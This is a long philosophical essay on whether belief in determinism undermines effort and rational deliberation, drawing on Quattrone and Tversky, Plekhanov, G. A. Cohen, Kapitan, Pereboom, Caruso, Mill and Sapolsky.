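In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) tested whether people act to produce signs of a good outcome. They had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could tolerate it, exercise, and then put the arm back in. Before the second attempt, the students heard that one type of heart is associated with a long life and another with heart disease and an early death. Some heard that exercise makes people with the good type tolerate cold water for longer, and others that it makes them tolerate it for less time. Keeping an arm in cold water can't change a person's type of heart, but 27 of the 38 students changed how long they kept the arm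 in, in the direction they had been told indicated the good type.

Only nine students admitted to trying. Those who denied it were much more likely than those who admitted it to conclude that they had the good type of heart. So the sign seems to have reassured mainly the students who didn't realise, or wouldn't acknowledge, that they were producing it.

*Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, 2010) explains self-deception in terms of interventions like Pearl's. When you set something yourself, it is no longer evidence about its usual causes. People deceive themselves by intervening and then treating their own action as something they merely observed. In four experiments, participants had to track dots as quickly as they could, and were told that speed indicated either above-average or below-average intelligence. They deceived themselves only when the feedback on their speed was vague,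 which let them be unsure whether they had been trying.

Psychologists disagree about how literally to take the word "deceive" in "self-deception". *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes one influential view, that self-deception is just judgement biased by what we want, and the opposite view, that one part of the self really does manipulate the information another part gets. On either view, acting for a sign is a poor model for someone who wants to improve the world, because it works best when you don't notice what you are doing, and even then it doesn't change the heart.

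### A party for the lunar eclipse

Rudolf Stammler, a German philosopher of law, raised the political version of the objection in the 1890s. Marxists said that the development of capitalism would inevitably lead to socialism, and they also founded parties to bring it about. Stammler pointed out that nobody founds a party to bring about an eclipse of the moon. Augustine had told the monks to rebuke everybody because they couldn't know whom God had chosen. The Marxists couldn't give a similar reason for their efforts, because they claimed to know what would happen.

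*On the Role of the Individual in History* (1898), by Georgi Plekhanov, who introduced Marxism to many Russian revolutionaries, calls the example of a party formed to bring about an eclipse absurd because human action is not among the conditions that produce one. If it were, people convinced that the eclipse would happen without them still wouldn't join the party, but they would only be avoiding useless work, not giving up on action. Socialism is different because it consists of things people do.

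He explains this with arithmetic. Suppose that an event, A, will happen once a certain sum of circumstances, S, is in place. Someone proves to me that S will be in place by a certain time, so I go to sleep until then. But the calculation included my work, a. While I sleep, the sum is only S − a, and A may happen later, less fully, or not at all. Someone else, annoyed by my laziness, may take my place and contribute b. If b equals a, the sum is S again and A happens on time.

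The sums are right, but they make it hard to call A inevitable. If A might not happen because one capable worker went to sleep, it wasn't certain. Plekhanov sees this and replies that the forecaster miscounted, and that a better one would have allowed for my sleep, my replacement, and the encouragement others get from believing that history is on their side. This makes A certain again, but it also means that A would have happened even if I had slept, so my work wasn't necessary.

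Shaw (1988), in *Plekhanov on the role of the individual in history*, finds Plekhanov's treatment of free will and determinism unsatisfactory and thinks the issue is largely irrelevant to Marxism anyway. He gives Plekhanov more credit on how far individuals explain historical events. Plekhanov was right that people who believe in necessity can be energetic. His examples include the Puritans and Oliver Cromwell, who regarded his victories as the will of God and kept trying to win more. But these examples don't show that such effort was reasonable given the belief.

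The Canadian philosopher G. A. Cohen wrote that if the socialist revolution is inevitable, it is inevitable "because of what men, being rational, are bound to do", and not in spite of what they may do (a footnote quoted in Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen*, 2022). On this view, workers will be able to see that socialism is in their interest and enough of them will act on it, so the prediction already takes their effort into account. The World Socialist Movement's 1931 article *Why Socialism is inevitable* gives a similar answer to the economist Tugan-Baranowsky, who had asked why workers should struggle for something that must come anyway. It replies that capitalism does not turn into socialism without the workers' conscious effort.

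Cohen explicitly denies that socialism will come about whatever people do, so his view of history isn't fatalist in the sense that matters for effort, although Left Voice, a Trotskyist site, describes it as fatalist. A critic can more fairly doubt that anyone could know that socialism is certain to come. Writing in International Socialism in 1963, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre asked whether predictions about the future of society ever resemble predictions of eclipses. He noted that socialists, who had started out by telling working people that the existing order was not inevitable, had too often ended up telling them that its overthrow was inevitable.

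Even if the prediction is correct, Cohen's footnote leaves a difficulty about individuals, which is why he later gave the whole problem a chapter of *History, Labour, and Freedom* (1988). The footnote explains why socialism needs the working class, but not whether it needs a particular worker with a job and a family to lose.

### A reform with more supporters than it needs

In a hypothetical case, a town council has promised to reopen a clinic if at least 500 residents join a campaign for it, and 600 have joined. If all 600 left the campaign, the clinic would stay closed, so the reopening depends on what they do together. The difficulty is that if any one member left, 599 would remain and the clinic would still reopen.

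So if Ana says that the clinic will reopen whether or not she takes part, she is right. She isn't making the mistake that Chrysippus found in the idle argument, where the patient wrongly thought that she would recover without the doctor. The reply that outcomes depend on means shows that the campaign is necessary, but this doesn't imply that any particular member is.

Ana's friends may ask what would happen if everyone thought like that. The clinic would stay closed, but her going home won't make everyone else go home, so this doesn't show that the result depends on her. The question does give her a reason to do her share, because it would be unfair to use the clinic and leave the work to others.

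Cohen predicted revolution on the grounds that workers are rational. But if each worker can see that the revolution will succeed or fail whether or not she joins, and that taking part is dangerous, then a worker who cares mainly about her own interests may do better to stay at home. If enough workers reason like this, there will be no revolution. The American economist Mancur Olson made this objection to Marx in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). To keep the prediction, a Marxist has to suppose that workers are also moved by something other than self-interest, such as loyalty to each other, or that they benefit from the struggle itself.

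People may also join because they overestimate what their own choice does. In their other experiment, Quattrone and Tversky asked 315 undergraduates to imagine an election and say whether they would vote. Some read that the result would depend on which party's supporters turned out in larger numbers, and others that it would depend on voters who supported neither party. A single vote had the same tiny effect in both versions, but more students said they would vote in the first. They probably took their own decision as a sign of what thousands of like-minded people would do, then acted as if they could bring those people to the polls. The paper's subtitle calls this the voter's illusion. An evidential decision theorist might defend some of these students, since people who think alike do tend to act alike. Ana can't use this defence if she already knows that the other 599 are staying.

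Usually she wouldn't know that. Suppose she has only a list of 600 names, and each of the other 599 people has an independent 5 in 6 chance of seeing the campaign through. Her participation decides the outcome if exactly 499 of them do, which has a probability of about 4.4%. A 4.4% chance of saving a clinic is well worth an evening's work. If each of them instead has a 9 in 10 chance, the probability falls to about one in seven million. That figure is probably too low for a real campaign, because people's decisions aren't independent. A scandal or a storm, for example, could keep hundreds of them away at once.

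Like the probabilities in the air raid, these describe only what Ana knows, so a determinist can still give herself a 4.4% chance of making the difference. That chance would no longer give her a reason to act if she were certain that the campaign would succeed without her. Believing that everything is determined doesn't give anyone this certainty, but confidence in a theory of history might.

### Hastening the outcome or easing its costs

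Someone who is certain of an outcome may still be able to affect when it happens and how much it costs. Suppose the campaign to reopen the clinic needs 3,000 hours of work, and each supporter gives one hour a week. With 500 supporters it takes six weeks, and with 600 it takes five. The clinic would have reopened without the extra 100 supporters, but a week later. If it treats 70 patients a week, they get 70 more people treated, an average of 0.7 each for five hours' work.

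Marx himself gave this kind of reason when he wrote that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can shorten and lessen the birth pangs. An article from the Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls this a feeble attempt to escape a contradiction, because Marx thought that the laws of capitalist production determine the timing of events as well as their nature. If those laws work through what people do, this objection is no better than the idle argument, since an early revolution could be determined by early effort. The objection would be strong if the laws fixed the date regardless of what anyone did, but a Marxist who believed that could not also claim that people can shorten the birth pangs.

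A person's help can affect how an outcome is achieved and what others give up for it, as well as when it happens. Ana might join because the work is easier when more people share it, or because she is a nurse and can stop the campaign from making promises that the clinic can't keep. Similarly, if another man of equal ability takes the place of Plekhanov's sleeper, the event happens on time, but the other man loses the chance to do something else. If the sleeper had stayed awake, he would have freed the other man's time, which might have done a great deal of good or none, depending on how the other man would have used it.

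In *Hegel in Marx*, one of his Gifford Lectures, Cohen returned to Marx's phrase about shortening the birth pangs. He accepts that doing so could be a very difficult and important task, and that a Marxist could blame the mistakes of Russian and German communists for making the transition longer and more terrible than it had to be. But by then he thought the picture of socialists as midwives to history was plainly false and had done a lot of damage. He says that people who are sure they are bound to get the answer can easily think they already have it.

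He thought the worst effect was on planning. A midwife delivers the baby but doesn't design it, so socialists who thought of themselves as midwives paid too little attention to how a socialist society would work. Cohen says they should have been writing recipes for that society, so that they would know what to do with power and could persuade people who were reasonably attached to the existing system. The supporters of the clinic could make the same mistake on a small scale. They can be sure that it will reopen without knowing how many nurses it will have or whether it will open at weekends, and they could still spend their evenings on those questions.

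## Whether a determinist can deliberate rationally

Hobbes explained why the health minister's month of study isn't wasted. He didn't explain how she can seriously consider signing either of two vaccine orders if, as a determinist, she believes only one of them is possible for her to sign. Critics of determinism think nobody can consistently hold that belief while seriously considering both orders.

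Honderich, in *Tomis Kapitan*, asks whether people can take their own deliberation seriously without assuming that determinism is false. The answer depends on what a person must believe while making up her mind.

Deliberation, in this debate, means working out what to do when you have several options and can't do more than one of them. Pereboom defines it as an active mental process that may, but need not, include weighing reasons. This is different from predicting what you will do. *Sceptical Deliberations* (Chevarie-Cossette 2020) separates the questions "Shall I?", "Should I?" and "Will I?". The answer to "should" or "will" is a belief, but the answer to "shall" is a decision. The secretary might correctly predict that the minister will sign the cheaper order, and the minister might predict it too from her usual behaviour, but neither prediction gets the order signed. If the vaccines were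 equally good and equally cheap, she would have nothing left to find out but would still have to choose.

"Rational" has a narrow meaning here as well. A person deliberates rationally only if the beliefs that bear on her deliberation are consistent, and deliberation can be useful without being rational in this sense. Chevarie-Cossette imagines an eccentric dean who will offer you a job if you deliberate about whether to accept it before anyone has offered it. Deliberating would get you the offer, but it would be irrational, because you know that you have nothing to accept yet. So even if Hobbes is right that deliberation is useful in a determined world, a determinist might be unable to deliberate without contradicting herself.

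Deliberation-compatibilists think one can rationally deliberate while believing that factors beyond one's control determine one's actions, and deliberation-incompatibilists deny this. These positions are independent of the better-known ones on free will. Caruso, in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* (2020), and Pereboom both defend deliberation-compatibilism, although they think determinism would rule out free will.

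### The charge of inconsistency

Immanuel Kant held in 1785 that a rational being has to regard itself as free when it reasons about what to do. In *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, Kapitan (1986) explains that some readers take this to mean that a deliberator must assume nothing has yet determined her choice. Several twentieth-century philosophers argued for that claim. Richard Taylor thought that a person who deliberates must believe the choice is up to him, and that he can't believe this if he thinks earlier conditions beyond his control will produce it. Carl Ginet argued that a deliberator must believe his choice is effective, and that determinism would make every choice ineffective.

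Kapitan replies to Ginet that a determinist can regard her choices as essential links in the chains of causes that lead to her actions. She doesn't have to think of them as ineffective, like a prisoner's choice to leave his cell, which makes no difference to whether he leaves.

Peter van Inwagen's version is harder to answer. He argues that if someone deliberates about whether to do one thing or another, his behaviour shows that he believes he can do the first and believes he can do the second. Anyone who rejects free will therefore contradicts his own theory whenever he makes up his mind, and condemns himself to "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency". The argument against a determinist is then:

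1. Anyone who deliberates between two options believes that she can take the first and that she can take the second.
2. A determinist believes that she can take only one of them.
3. So a determinist who deliberates has inconsistent beliefs.

Line 2 assumes that people would be unable to do otherwise if determinism were true. Lewis would have rejected this assumption, because he thought he was able to raise his hand even if earlier causes determined that he would put it down. Yishai Cohen, a deliberation-incompatibilist, admits in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation* that his position becomes extremely difficult to defend without it. But many deliberation-compatibilists are willing to grant the assumption, so the dispute has mostly been about line 1.

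Taylor supported line 1 with the example of a soldier who knows that an order about whether to bear arms is posted every day and that he has no choice but to obey it. Today's order is already posted, but he hasn't read it. He seems unable to deliberate about whether to arm himself, even though he doesn't know what he will do. Taylor thinks this is because the soldier doesn't believe that both options are open to him. A determinist seems to be in the same position, except that she believes her actions were settled long before she was born.

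The minister plausibly can't deliberate about signing the first order if she already believes that something has determined her to sign it. But Kapitan points out that she can lack that belief without believing that nothing has determined her to sign it. As a determinist, she thinks that causes have already settled which order she will sign, but she has no view about which one. She contradicts herself only if deliberation requires her to believe that nothing has settled the matter, and the deliberation-incompatibilist has to show that it does.

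### Options that are open as far as one knows

Kapitan imagines a hiker who stops at a fork in the path and considers both branches. When a companion asks whether he can take either one, the hiker says he can, depending on which he chooses. He can't yet tell which he will take. When the companion asks whether anything will cause him to take one path, he says he isn't aware of any such thing and that, as far as he can tell, it is entirely up to him.

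For Kapitan, the important words are "as far as I can tell". When the hiker takes both paths to be open, he presumes that none of his beliefs settles which one he will take, but he doesn't have to presume that nothing in the universe settles it. A doctor uses "possible" in the same way when she says that measles and rubella are both possible causes of a rash. She thinks the cause is already settled, but she can't tell from her evidence which virus it is.

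Other philosophers have developed the same idea. Dennett wrote in *Elbow Room* that a person has a real opportunity when her deliberation will be decisive and, as far as she knows, more than one alternative is "possible". Dana Nelkin holds that a deliberator must believe that she has several alternatives and that her deliberation will explain why she takes one rather than another. According to *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, people's ignorance of what they will decide could explain why they seem free if they are not, and could be part of what their freedom consists in if they are.

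Pereboom's openness condition is the most careful statement of the answer. To deliberate rationally among several options, you must not be certain, for any of them, that you will take it or that you won't. Taking each option must also be consistent with everything you currently treat as settled, or at least you must not believe that it conflicts. You treat something as settled when you believe it and disregard any doubts about it while deliberating.

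The minister meets this condition. She treats it as settled that regulators have licensed both vaccines and that she can afford either. Signing the first order is consistent with those beliefs and with determinism. Even if she believes that one of the two signatures is impossible, she has no belief that rules out the first in particular. To get such a belief, she would have to know the past and the laws of nature in enough detail to predict her own decision.

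The exception for unnoticed conflicts covers people who forget their plans. Kapitan describes a Mr Hawkins, who decides at 10 a.m. to take his son bowling at 3 p.m. and asks his secretary to remind him at 2:45. At 2:44, with his mind on work, he starts wondering whether to play golf at 3. Golf conflicts with his bowling plan, which he hasn't given up, as he will admit when his secretary reminds him a minute later. But he doesn't notice the conflict while deliberating, so it would be harsh to call him irrational.

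On any account like this, a being that knew everything could not deliberate, because it would already know what it was going to do. Kapitan accepts this consequence. The minister could not deliberate either if she somehow obtained a prediction that she would sign and was certain of it. Determinists can accept that as well, because the prediction is what would stop her deliberating. Before she had it, she could deliberate while believing that her signature would have causes.

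### A room with two doors

Van Inwagen has an example that seems to defeat the openness condition. A woman is in a room with two doors. She believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but she has no idea which is which. Van Inwagen asks us to imagine her deliberating about which door to leave by.

Suppose a woman believes that one of two doors is locked but doesn't know which. Most philosophers on both sides agree that she can't rationally deliberate about which door to open. As Nelkin says, she can deliberate about which door to try, but that is a different question. Yet she meets the openness condition, since she isn't certain whether she will leave by the left door, and leaving by it is consistent with everything she knows. Worse, she seems to be just like a determinist, who also believes that one of her options is closed and doesn't know which.

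The deliberation-compatibilist needs to explain what is wrong with deliberating in the room without implying that the minister's deliberation has the same fault. Pereboom does this by adding an efficacy condition. For each option, you must believe that if your deliberation led you to judge it best, you would, under normal conditions, take it on the basis of that deliberation. In 1986, Kapitan had similarly proposed that a person sees an option as open only if she presumes that she would take it if and only if she chose to.

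The woman in the room can't believe that she would leave by whichever door she judged best, because she knows that one is locked. The minister can believe that she would sign the order for whichever vaccine she judged better. Determinism doesn't make that belief false, for the same reason that it doesn't make it false that 30 children would have died without the measles campaign. The philosopher Hilary Bok located the difference in what deliberation affects. The door stays locked whatever the woman thinks, but which order the minister signs depends on what she concludes. The efficacy condition also explains why Taylor's soldier can't deliberate, since he will follow the order on the board whatever he thinks is best.

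The efficacy condition isn't enough without the openness condition either. Kapitan's example is Nadia, who believes she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose it. But chocolate gives her a horrible rash and she dislikes the taste, and she believes these facts will cause her not to choose it. So chocolate isn't among the flavours she deliberates about, although choosing it would be effective.

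| | Consistent with what she treats as settled? | Would she do it if she judged it best? | Can she deliberate about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister: signing either order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Woman in the room: leaving by either door | Yes | Not if that door is locked | No |
| Nadia: eating chocolate ice cream | No | Yes | No |

The phrase "under normal conditions" allows for weakness of will. Cohen describes a millionaire deliberating about how much of her income to give to charity, who suspects that she will give less than she thinks she should. She can surely deliberate rationally, although she doesn't fully trust herself to act on her conclusion. Pereboom can say that she would act on it under normal conditions, but that her conditions may turn out not to be normal.

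Deliberation-incompatibilists can still insist that the determinist's position is like the woman's. Kapitan tests this by returning to Nadia. She has ruled out chocolate and has 32 flavours left when an astrologer convinces her that it is already determined that she won't choose a particular one of them, though she doesn't know which. If deliberation required her to think that nothing had settled any of her choices, she would have to go without ice cream. Kapitan finds this unreasonable, because Nadia is hungry, has definite likes and dislikes, and knows that she will get whichever flavour she orders. A full determinist believes the same about 31 of the 32 flavours, and Kapitan thinks that she can deliberate too. He admits that some people's intuitions may differ, and suggests that experimental psychology might have to settle the matter.

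The difference from the locked room is easier to see with more options. A woman who picks one of 32 doors when 31 are locked will almost certainly fail to get out, but Nadia will get whichever of 32 flavours she picks, even if the past has ruled out the other 31. The past has determined which flavour she orders, so she can't order pistachio and then find that it was one of the flavours she couldn't order.

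### A door that a predictor has unlocked

Pećnjak and Anić (2026), in *A Note on Determinism and Deliberation*, discuss a case that combines the two situations. The case comes from Levy's *Determinist deliberations*, which argues that determinists can deliberate without inconsistent beliefs. Sally is in a room with two doors, one of them locked. She knows that a perfectly reliable predictor has worked out which door she will choose, and that this door is the unlocked one. Levy thinks she can deliberate, because which door she goes through depends on what she concludes.

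Pećnjak and Anić disagree, saying that Sally might as well grab a handle without thinking, because whichever door she goes for will be the unlocked one. That would be true if she only wanted to leave the room. But suppose she wants to reach the street, and one door leads there while the other leads to a yard. If she grabs a handle at random, she has an even chance of ending up in the yard, while a few seconds' thought will take her to the street. Pećnjak and Anić have shown that she needn't worry about which door is locked, but she still has reason to think about where each one leads.

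Sally does cause some trouble for the efficacy condition. Suppose she chooses the street. If we hold the past fixed, as Lewis did, the door to the yard would still have been locked if she had judged the yard better, so she would not have got through. If we let the prediction change with her choice, the door would have been open. So whether she meets the condition depends on which kind of counterfactual Pereboom's "would" expresses. Ordinary deliberators don't have this problem, because nobody has predicted their choice and blocked the other options in advance. On either reading, the minister would have signed the other order if she had judged it better.

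Pećnjak and Anić also claim, more sweepingly, that nobody in a determined world deliberates at all. They define deliberation as something the agent initiates and controls by her own extra effort, and they argue that under determinism initial conditions and laws have all the control, while the person is only where the thinking happens. If control excludes earlier causes, they are right that a determined world contains no deliberation. But the minister would still be comparing the vaccines, and she would still order the worse one if she compared them badly. Whatever we call this process, she would have the same reasons to go through it carefully. There is still the question of whether the process is really hers when earlier causes produce it.

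### Caruso's clothes

Caruso offers a shorter argument that determinists can deliberate rationally. One morning he rationally deliberated about what to wear, considering the weather, whom he might see and what looked best, while believing that conditions beyond his control determined his actions. He concludes that it is possible to do both, as deliberation-compatibilism claims.

Caruso models this on the British philosopher G. E. Moore's proof that the external world exists, which starts from facts more certain than any philosophical argument against them. He says he is surer of the two facts about his morning than of any argument that they can't both be true.

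An opponent can deny the conclusion of a proof like this and reject one of its premises. If determinists can't deliberate rationally, then Caruso didn't both believe in determinism and deliberate rationally that morning, whatever he thinks. The opponent has to say which he didn't do. She might say that he didn't really believe in determinism. Caruso replies that assuming this merely because he was deliberating begs the question, and that if someone believes that he believes something, that seems to be enough for him to believe it.

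She would do better to accept that Caruso is a determinist and that he deliberated, but deny that he did so rationally. Caruso agrees that this approach is more promising. He can remember checking the weather, but he can't confirm from memory that all his beliefs were consistent, because people often hold inconsistent beliefs without noticing. So "I deliberated rationally", which the proof needs, is less certain than "I deliberated".

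The example makes the opponent's view somewhat harder to defend. Millions of people who have never thought about determinism might hold a hidden belief that it is false, but Caruso has thought about it for years and denies having that belief. Kapitan had already argued, more modestly, that the denials of deliberating determinists are some evidence that they don't hold indeterministic beliefs. The opponent has to identify the inconsistent belief and show that deliberation requires it. In reply, Caruso uses Pereboom's two conditions to explain how his beliefs could be consistent, and his case rests more on this explanation than on the proof. When he was choosing a shirt, he was not certain which one he would pick, and he could believe that he would put on whichever shirt he judged best.

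### Widerker's objection

Widerker (2019), in *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism*, argues that Pereboom's two conditions don't correctly separate cases where deliberation is rational from cases where it isn't. He considers Pereboom's defence the most sophisticated one available, but thinks Pereboom can't use it to explain why deliberating would be irrational in one situation and rational in another that deliberation-compatibilists regard as unproblematic.

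Widerker asks us to imagine an experiment in which researchers arrange Jones's brain while he is asleep, so that when he wakes he will undergo a process in which he seems to himself to be composing a poem. They tell him this, and he believes them. Someone who is really composing a poem has the impression that she determines how it goes. Jones has the same impression, but he has to regard it as an illusion, because he thinks the researchers determined how the poem would go. Widerker says it is then unclear whether Jones is composing a poem at all.

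He thinks deliberation is similar. If the researchers told Jones that they had arranged for him to deliberate in a particular way, he would have to regard his sense of controlling the deliberation as an illusion too. He might still be uncertain what he would decide and believe that he would do whatever he judged best, so he could apparently meet both of Pereboom's conditions without deliberating in the ordinary sense. A determinist believes that the past and the laws of nature have determined her thinking just as thoroughly, so it is hard to see why she would be any better off.

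One possible reply is that the case leaves out something important about how the researchers did it. Suppose they arranged for the minister to conclude that the second vaccine was better whatever the trial data showed. If she knew this, reading the data would be pointless, since her conclusion would not depend on them. A determinist doesn't have to believe this about herself. She thinks the data are among the causes of her conclusion, and that she would have concluded something else if they had been different. That would explain why Jones should distrust his thinking and the minister needn't distrust hers.

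Pereboom's conditions don't mention this difference, so he would have to add to them. Cohen considers adding a requirement, which draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on responsibility, that the deliberator believe her action will come from a process that responds to reasons at least some of the time. But Widerker could then change the example so that the researchers leave Jones as responsive to reasons as anyone else and only make sure his responses lead to the decision they want.

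In this version, I doubt that Jones should stop deliberating, because if he deliberated less carefully, he would have to expect a worse decision, just as anyone would. Caruso similarly thinks that the agent in Cohen's manipulation cases can rationally deliberate even though she believes that scientists have settled her choice. Someone who finds that incredible will side with Widerker. But it is unclear which impression Widerker is calling an illusion. Jones's impression could be that his thoughts lead to his decision, which is accurate, or that nothing determined those thoughts, which is an illusion, as a determinist will say about everyone who has that impression.

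### Deciding to do what you believe you can't

Chevarie-Cossette thinks that both sides should be asking about leeway sceptics, people who think that they never have real alternatives, instead of determinists. A determinist may reasonably believe that she has leeway, because she may reasonably believe that leeway is compatible with determinism. Even if she is wrong about that, her deliberation can be rational. The ancient physician Galen could deliberate rationally about whether to bleed a patient, although he was wrong to think that bleeding could help.

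He also thinks that van Inwagen's requirement is too strong. In one example, James is deciding whether to walk to work along Oxford Street or Divinity Street. He has no belief about whether either street is blocked, but he assumes for practical purposes that both are clear. People do this with most of their plans, and it is rational. So a deliberator only has to lack the belief that one of her options is closed, rather than believe that they are all open. This helps people who have no opinion about leeway, but not leeway sceptics, who believe that all but one of their options are closed.

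His argument that she can't deliberate rationally goes through decisions:

1. Deliberation aims at a decision, so a leeway sceptic can rationally deliberate between two options only if she can rationally decide on one of them.
2. She can't rationally decide on either if she believes that one of them is something she can't do and doesn't know which.
3. A leeway sceptic believes this whenever she hasn't yet worked out what she will do.
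4. So she can't rationally deliberate.

Chevarie-Cossette supports line 2 by noting that it would be strange to decide "I shall swim this afternoon, though I cannot", or to tell someone "I can't help you, but I promise I will." We make decisions and promises so that we and other people can plan, and a plan is useless if it relies on something you believe is impossible. He thinks it is almost as bad to say "I can't do one of these two things, and I don't know which, but I shall do this one."

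His example is Skye, a leeway sceptic who is deliberating about whether to run or swim. She is better off than someone choosing between two films when he knows that one of them is no longer showing. Once she has decided to run, she can predict that she will run and infer that she can. But she can make that inference only after deciding, so for a moment she has decided to do something that, for all she believes, she can't do.

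This conflict can last much longer. Suppose Skye promises to visit her mother in two weeks but suspects for a week that she won't go. Because she thinks people can do only what they actually do, she must also suspect that she can't go. Someone who believes in leeway can think "I may well not go, but I can" and keep the promise without conflict.

An obvious reply uses the efficacy condition. The man's decision to see a film will be useless if the cinema isn't showing it, but Skye will run if she decides to. Chevarie-Cossette answers that this reply amounts to explaining "can" as "would if one decided to". If that is what "can" means, Skye could have gone swimming, because she would have gone if she had decided to. She would then have leeway, and leeway scepticism would be false.

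The sceptic could say that "can" has two meanings. In the one that matters for deliberation, you can do whatever you would do if you decided to. In the other, you can do only what the whole past and the laws of nature leave possible, and this is the ability she denies when she rejects leeway. Chevarie-Cossette calls this reply ad hoc. He says that we exercise our freedom above all when we deliberate and decide, so the same kind of ability should matter in the debates about freedom and deliberation. He adds that "I am not free to swim this afternoon, but I shall" sounds just as odd as the version with "cannot".

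This is the weakest of his answers. When people say that they can't swim this afternoon, they mean that the pool is closed or that they have hurt a shoulder, and it is silly to decide to swim if you can't in that sense. Nobody means that the state of the universe in 1900 and the laws of nature rule it out. "I shall swim, unless the state of the universe in 1900 rules it out" is an odd thing to say but not a bad plan, since nobody could use the qualification to plan differently. Caruso argues for a similar distinction between the control needed for deliberation, which requires only that the action result from the agent's own decision, and the stronger control needed for blame and praise. If Caruso is right, the sceptic has an independent reason for using two senses of "can".

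She can also reply that, in the example of the promised visit, Skye suspects she can't go only because she suspects she won't. Skye has found no obstacle, such as a rail strike, that would stop her if she tried. So she should do what someone who believes in leeway should do, which is to buy the ticket now or tell her mother that she isn't sure.

Chevarie-Cossette then argues that leeway sceptics have no substitute for ordinary deliberation. Deliberating about what to try won't help, because the sceptic thinks that she can only try what she actually tries. Supposing that she has options won't help either, just as supposing that she has a million dollars doesn't give her a reason to phone her broker. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré suggested that sceptics should think of making up their minds as becoming aware of their intentions. But sometimes people don't yet have an intention and have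 to form one.

Desperate cases are the most awkward for Chevarie-Cossette. A climber whose hand is stuck under a boulder may doubt that he can cut it off, but he would be foolish not to consider it. A prisoner may decide to resist torture although he is convinced that he will fail. Chevarie-Cossette offers several responses. Perhaps the prisoner only decides to resist for as long as possible. Perhaps it isn't rational to believe that the option is impossible when so much is at stake. Or perhaps it is rational for the prisoner to make the decision because of what he stands to gain, although he is irrational in making it, like the person who deliberates about the dean's job.

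That last response shows that his conclusion would change little in practice. He says that leeway sceptics should deliberate because it is a good way of achieving their ends, and that it would be irrational for them to stop. He is sympathetic to leeway scepticism and suggests that a sceptic might decide that this kind of rationality matters less than we think. But he warns that this would be dangerous for her, since her opponents could then keep believing in leeway simply because it makes them happy. Cohen also thinks that if we discovered determinism was true, we would go on weighing reasons and doing things we justifiably believed would make the world better. On either view, the minister should still read the trial data before she signs.

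## Whether determined effort is still one's own doing

The minister reads the trial data, decides which vaccine is better and signs the order, and each step helps to cause the next. A critic can accept all this and still say that she does nothing. Pećnjak and Anić come close to saying this when they describe a person in a determined world as only the place where thinking happens. On this view, she doesn't perform her deliberation any more than she performs her digestion, though both have useful effects. If they are right, the world may still get better, but not through anything a person does.

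### Owen and Mill on who forms a character

Robert Owen, who ran the cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland, wrote in *A New View of Society* (1813) that "the character of man is, without a single exception, always formed for him". He thought that earlier generations give each person the ideas and habits that govern his conduct, and that nobody could ever form his own character. He blamed the world's evils on the belief that people do form their own characters, because those who hold it reward and punish each other for things they couldn't help, and end up hating each other.

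Owen still tried to improve people's lives. He believed that adults could bring up the same child as a cannibal or as a model of benevolence, so he planned a school for the villagers' children. Each child would learn on entering the playground at age two that he must try to make his companions happy, and the schoolmaster would keep teaching this rule. Owen also told other factory owners that if it paid them to keep their machinery in good repair, it would pay them to take equal care of their workers, whom he called "vital machines".

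Oddly, the doctrine implies that adults have enormous power over children's characters but none over their own. John Stuart Mill objected to this in *A System of Logic* (1843). He agreed that human actions have causes, but he knew how discouraging the idea could be. In his *Autobiography*, he recalled that when he was low it had weighed on him like an incubus, as if he had been scientifically proved to be the helpless slave of earlier circumstances.

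Mill blamed much of the trouble on the word "necessity". People apply it to death from starvation, which is certain if there is no food, and then carry the same sense of inevitability over to things that other causes can prevent. Poison also kills by cause and effect, but an antidote or a stomach pump will sometimes save the victim. He thought human actions were like the poisoning because, except in some cases of mania, no motive is so strong that another couldn't counteract it. Someone who forgets this may become a fatalist about himself, thinking, for example, that his upbringing made him selfish and that no effort of his own can change that.

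Mill replies that a person's wish to change his character is one of the circumstances that form it, and by no means the weakest. He can't become unselfish just by willing it, but his parents and teachers couldn't make him selfish just by willing it either. They could only put him in situations that made him selfish, and he can put himself in situations that make him less so. A man who wants to care more about strangers might volunteer at a hospice on Thursday evenings, and after a year he may well care more. In Chrysippus's terms, his volunteering and his becoming kinder are co-fated.

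Mill then imagines an Owenite objecting that saying "if we will" concedes the whole point, since circumstances also produce the will to change. Mill answers "Most true" and admits that if the Owenite stops there, "nothing can expel him" from his position. Mill says the wish to change comes from experience, such as suffering the results of one's own character, or from a strong feeling of admiration aroused by chance.

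He thinks this admission does no practical harm. Only someone who wants to change can be discouraged by the thought that he can't, and that person already has the wish that the Owenite says he couldn't have given himself.

This is right, but it passes over people whose wish to change is weak. Someone may wish that he cared about the poor, find that he doesn't care very much, and never go to the hospice. Mill's method would work for him if he used it, but whether he uses it depends on how strong the wish is. Mill more or less accepts this. He says that a person who has wished to change and failed is to that extent not free, and that only someone of confirmed virtue is completely free. So on his view people have different amounts of this freedom, and how much they have depends a lot on luck. Mill has shown that people help to form their own characters, which is enough to answer fatalism about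 the self, but he hasn't shown, or claimed to show, that anyone starts the process.

### Sapolsky on change without choice

Robert Sapolsky, a biologist and neurologist at Stanford University, is a famous modern defender of the Owenite's objection. In *Determined* (2023), he traces an act back from the neurons that fired a moment earlier to that morning's hormones, the person's childhood, the womb, genes and culture, and finds no place for free will. He asks readers to imagine a student at a university graduation and a man collecting the rubbish there. He argues that if the two had swapped genes, wombs, childhoods and everything else they didn't control, the rubbish collector would be the one graduating.

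Readers often ask how a person or a society could improve if determinism is true. Sapolsky (2025), in *In defense of our lives as biological machines*, replies that change plainly happens, but that "rather than choosing to change, we are changed by circumstance". How a circumstance changes us depends on who we already are. He imagines three people watching *Hotel Rwanda*, a film about a man who took great risks to save people from genocide. One comes out deeply moved, one admires the camerawork and one is annoyed that the cinema was hot. The one who was moved resolves to read about the genocide, but whether she does depends on how much self-control she has, which is itself a product of her life.

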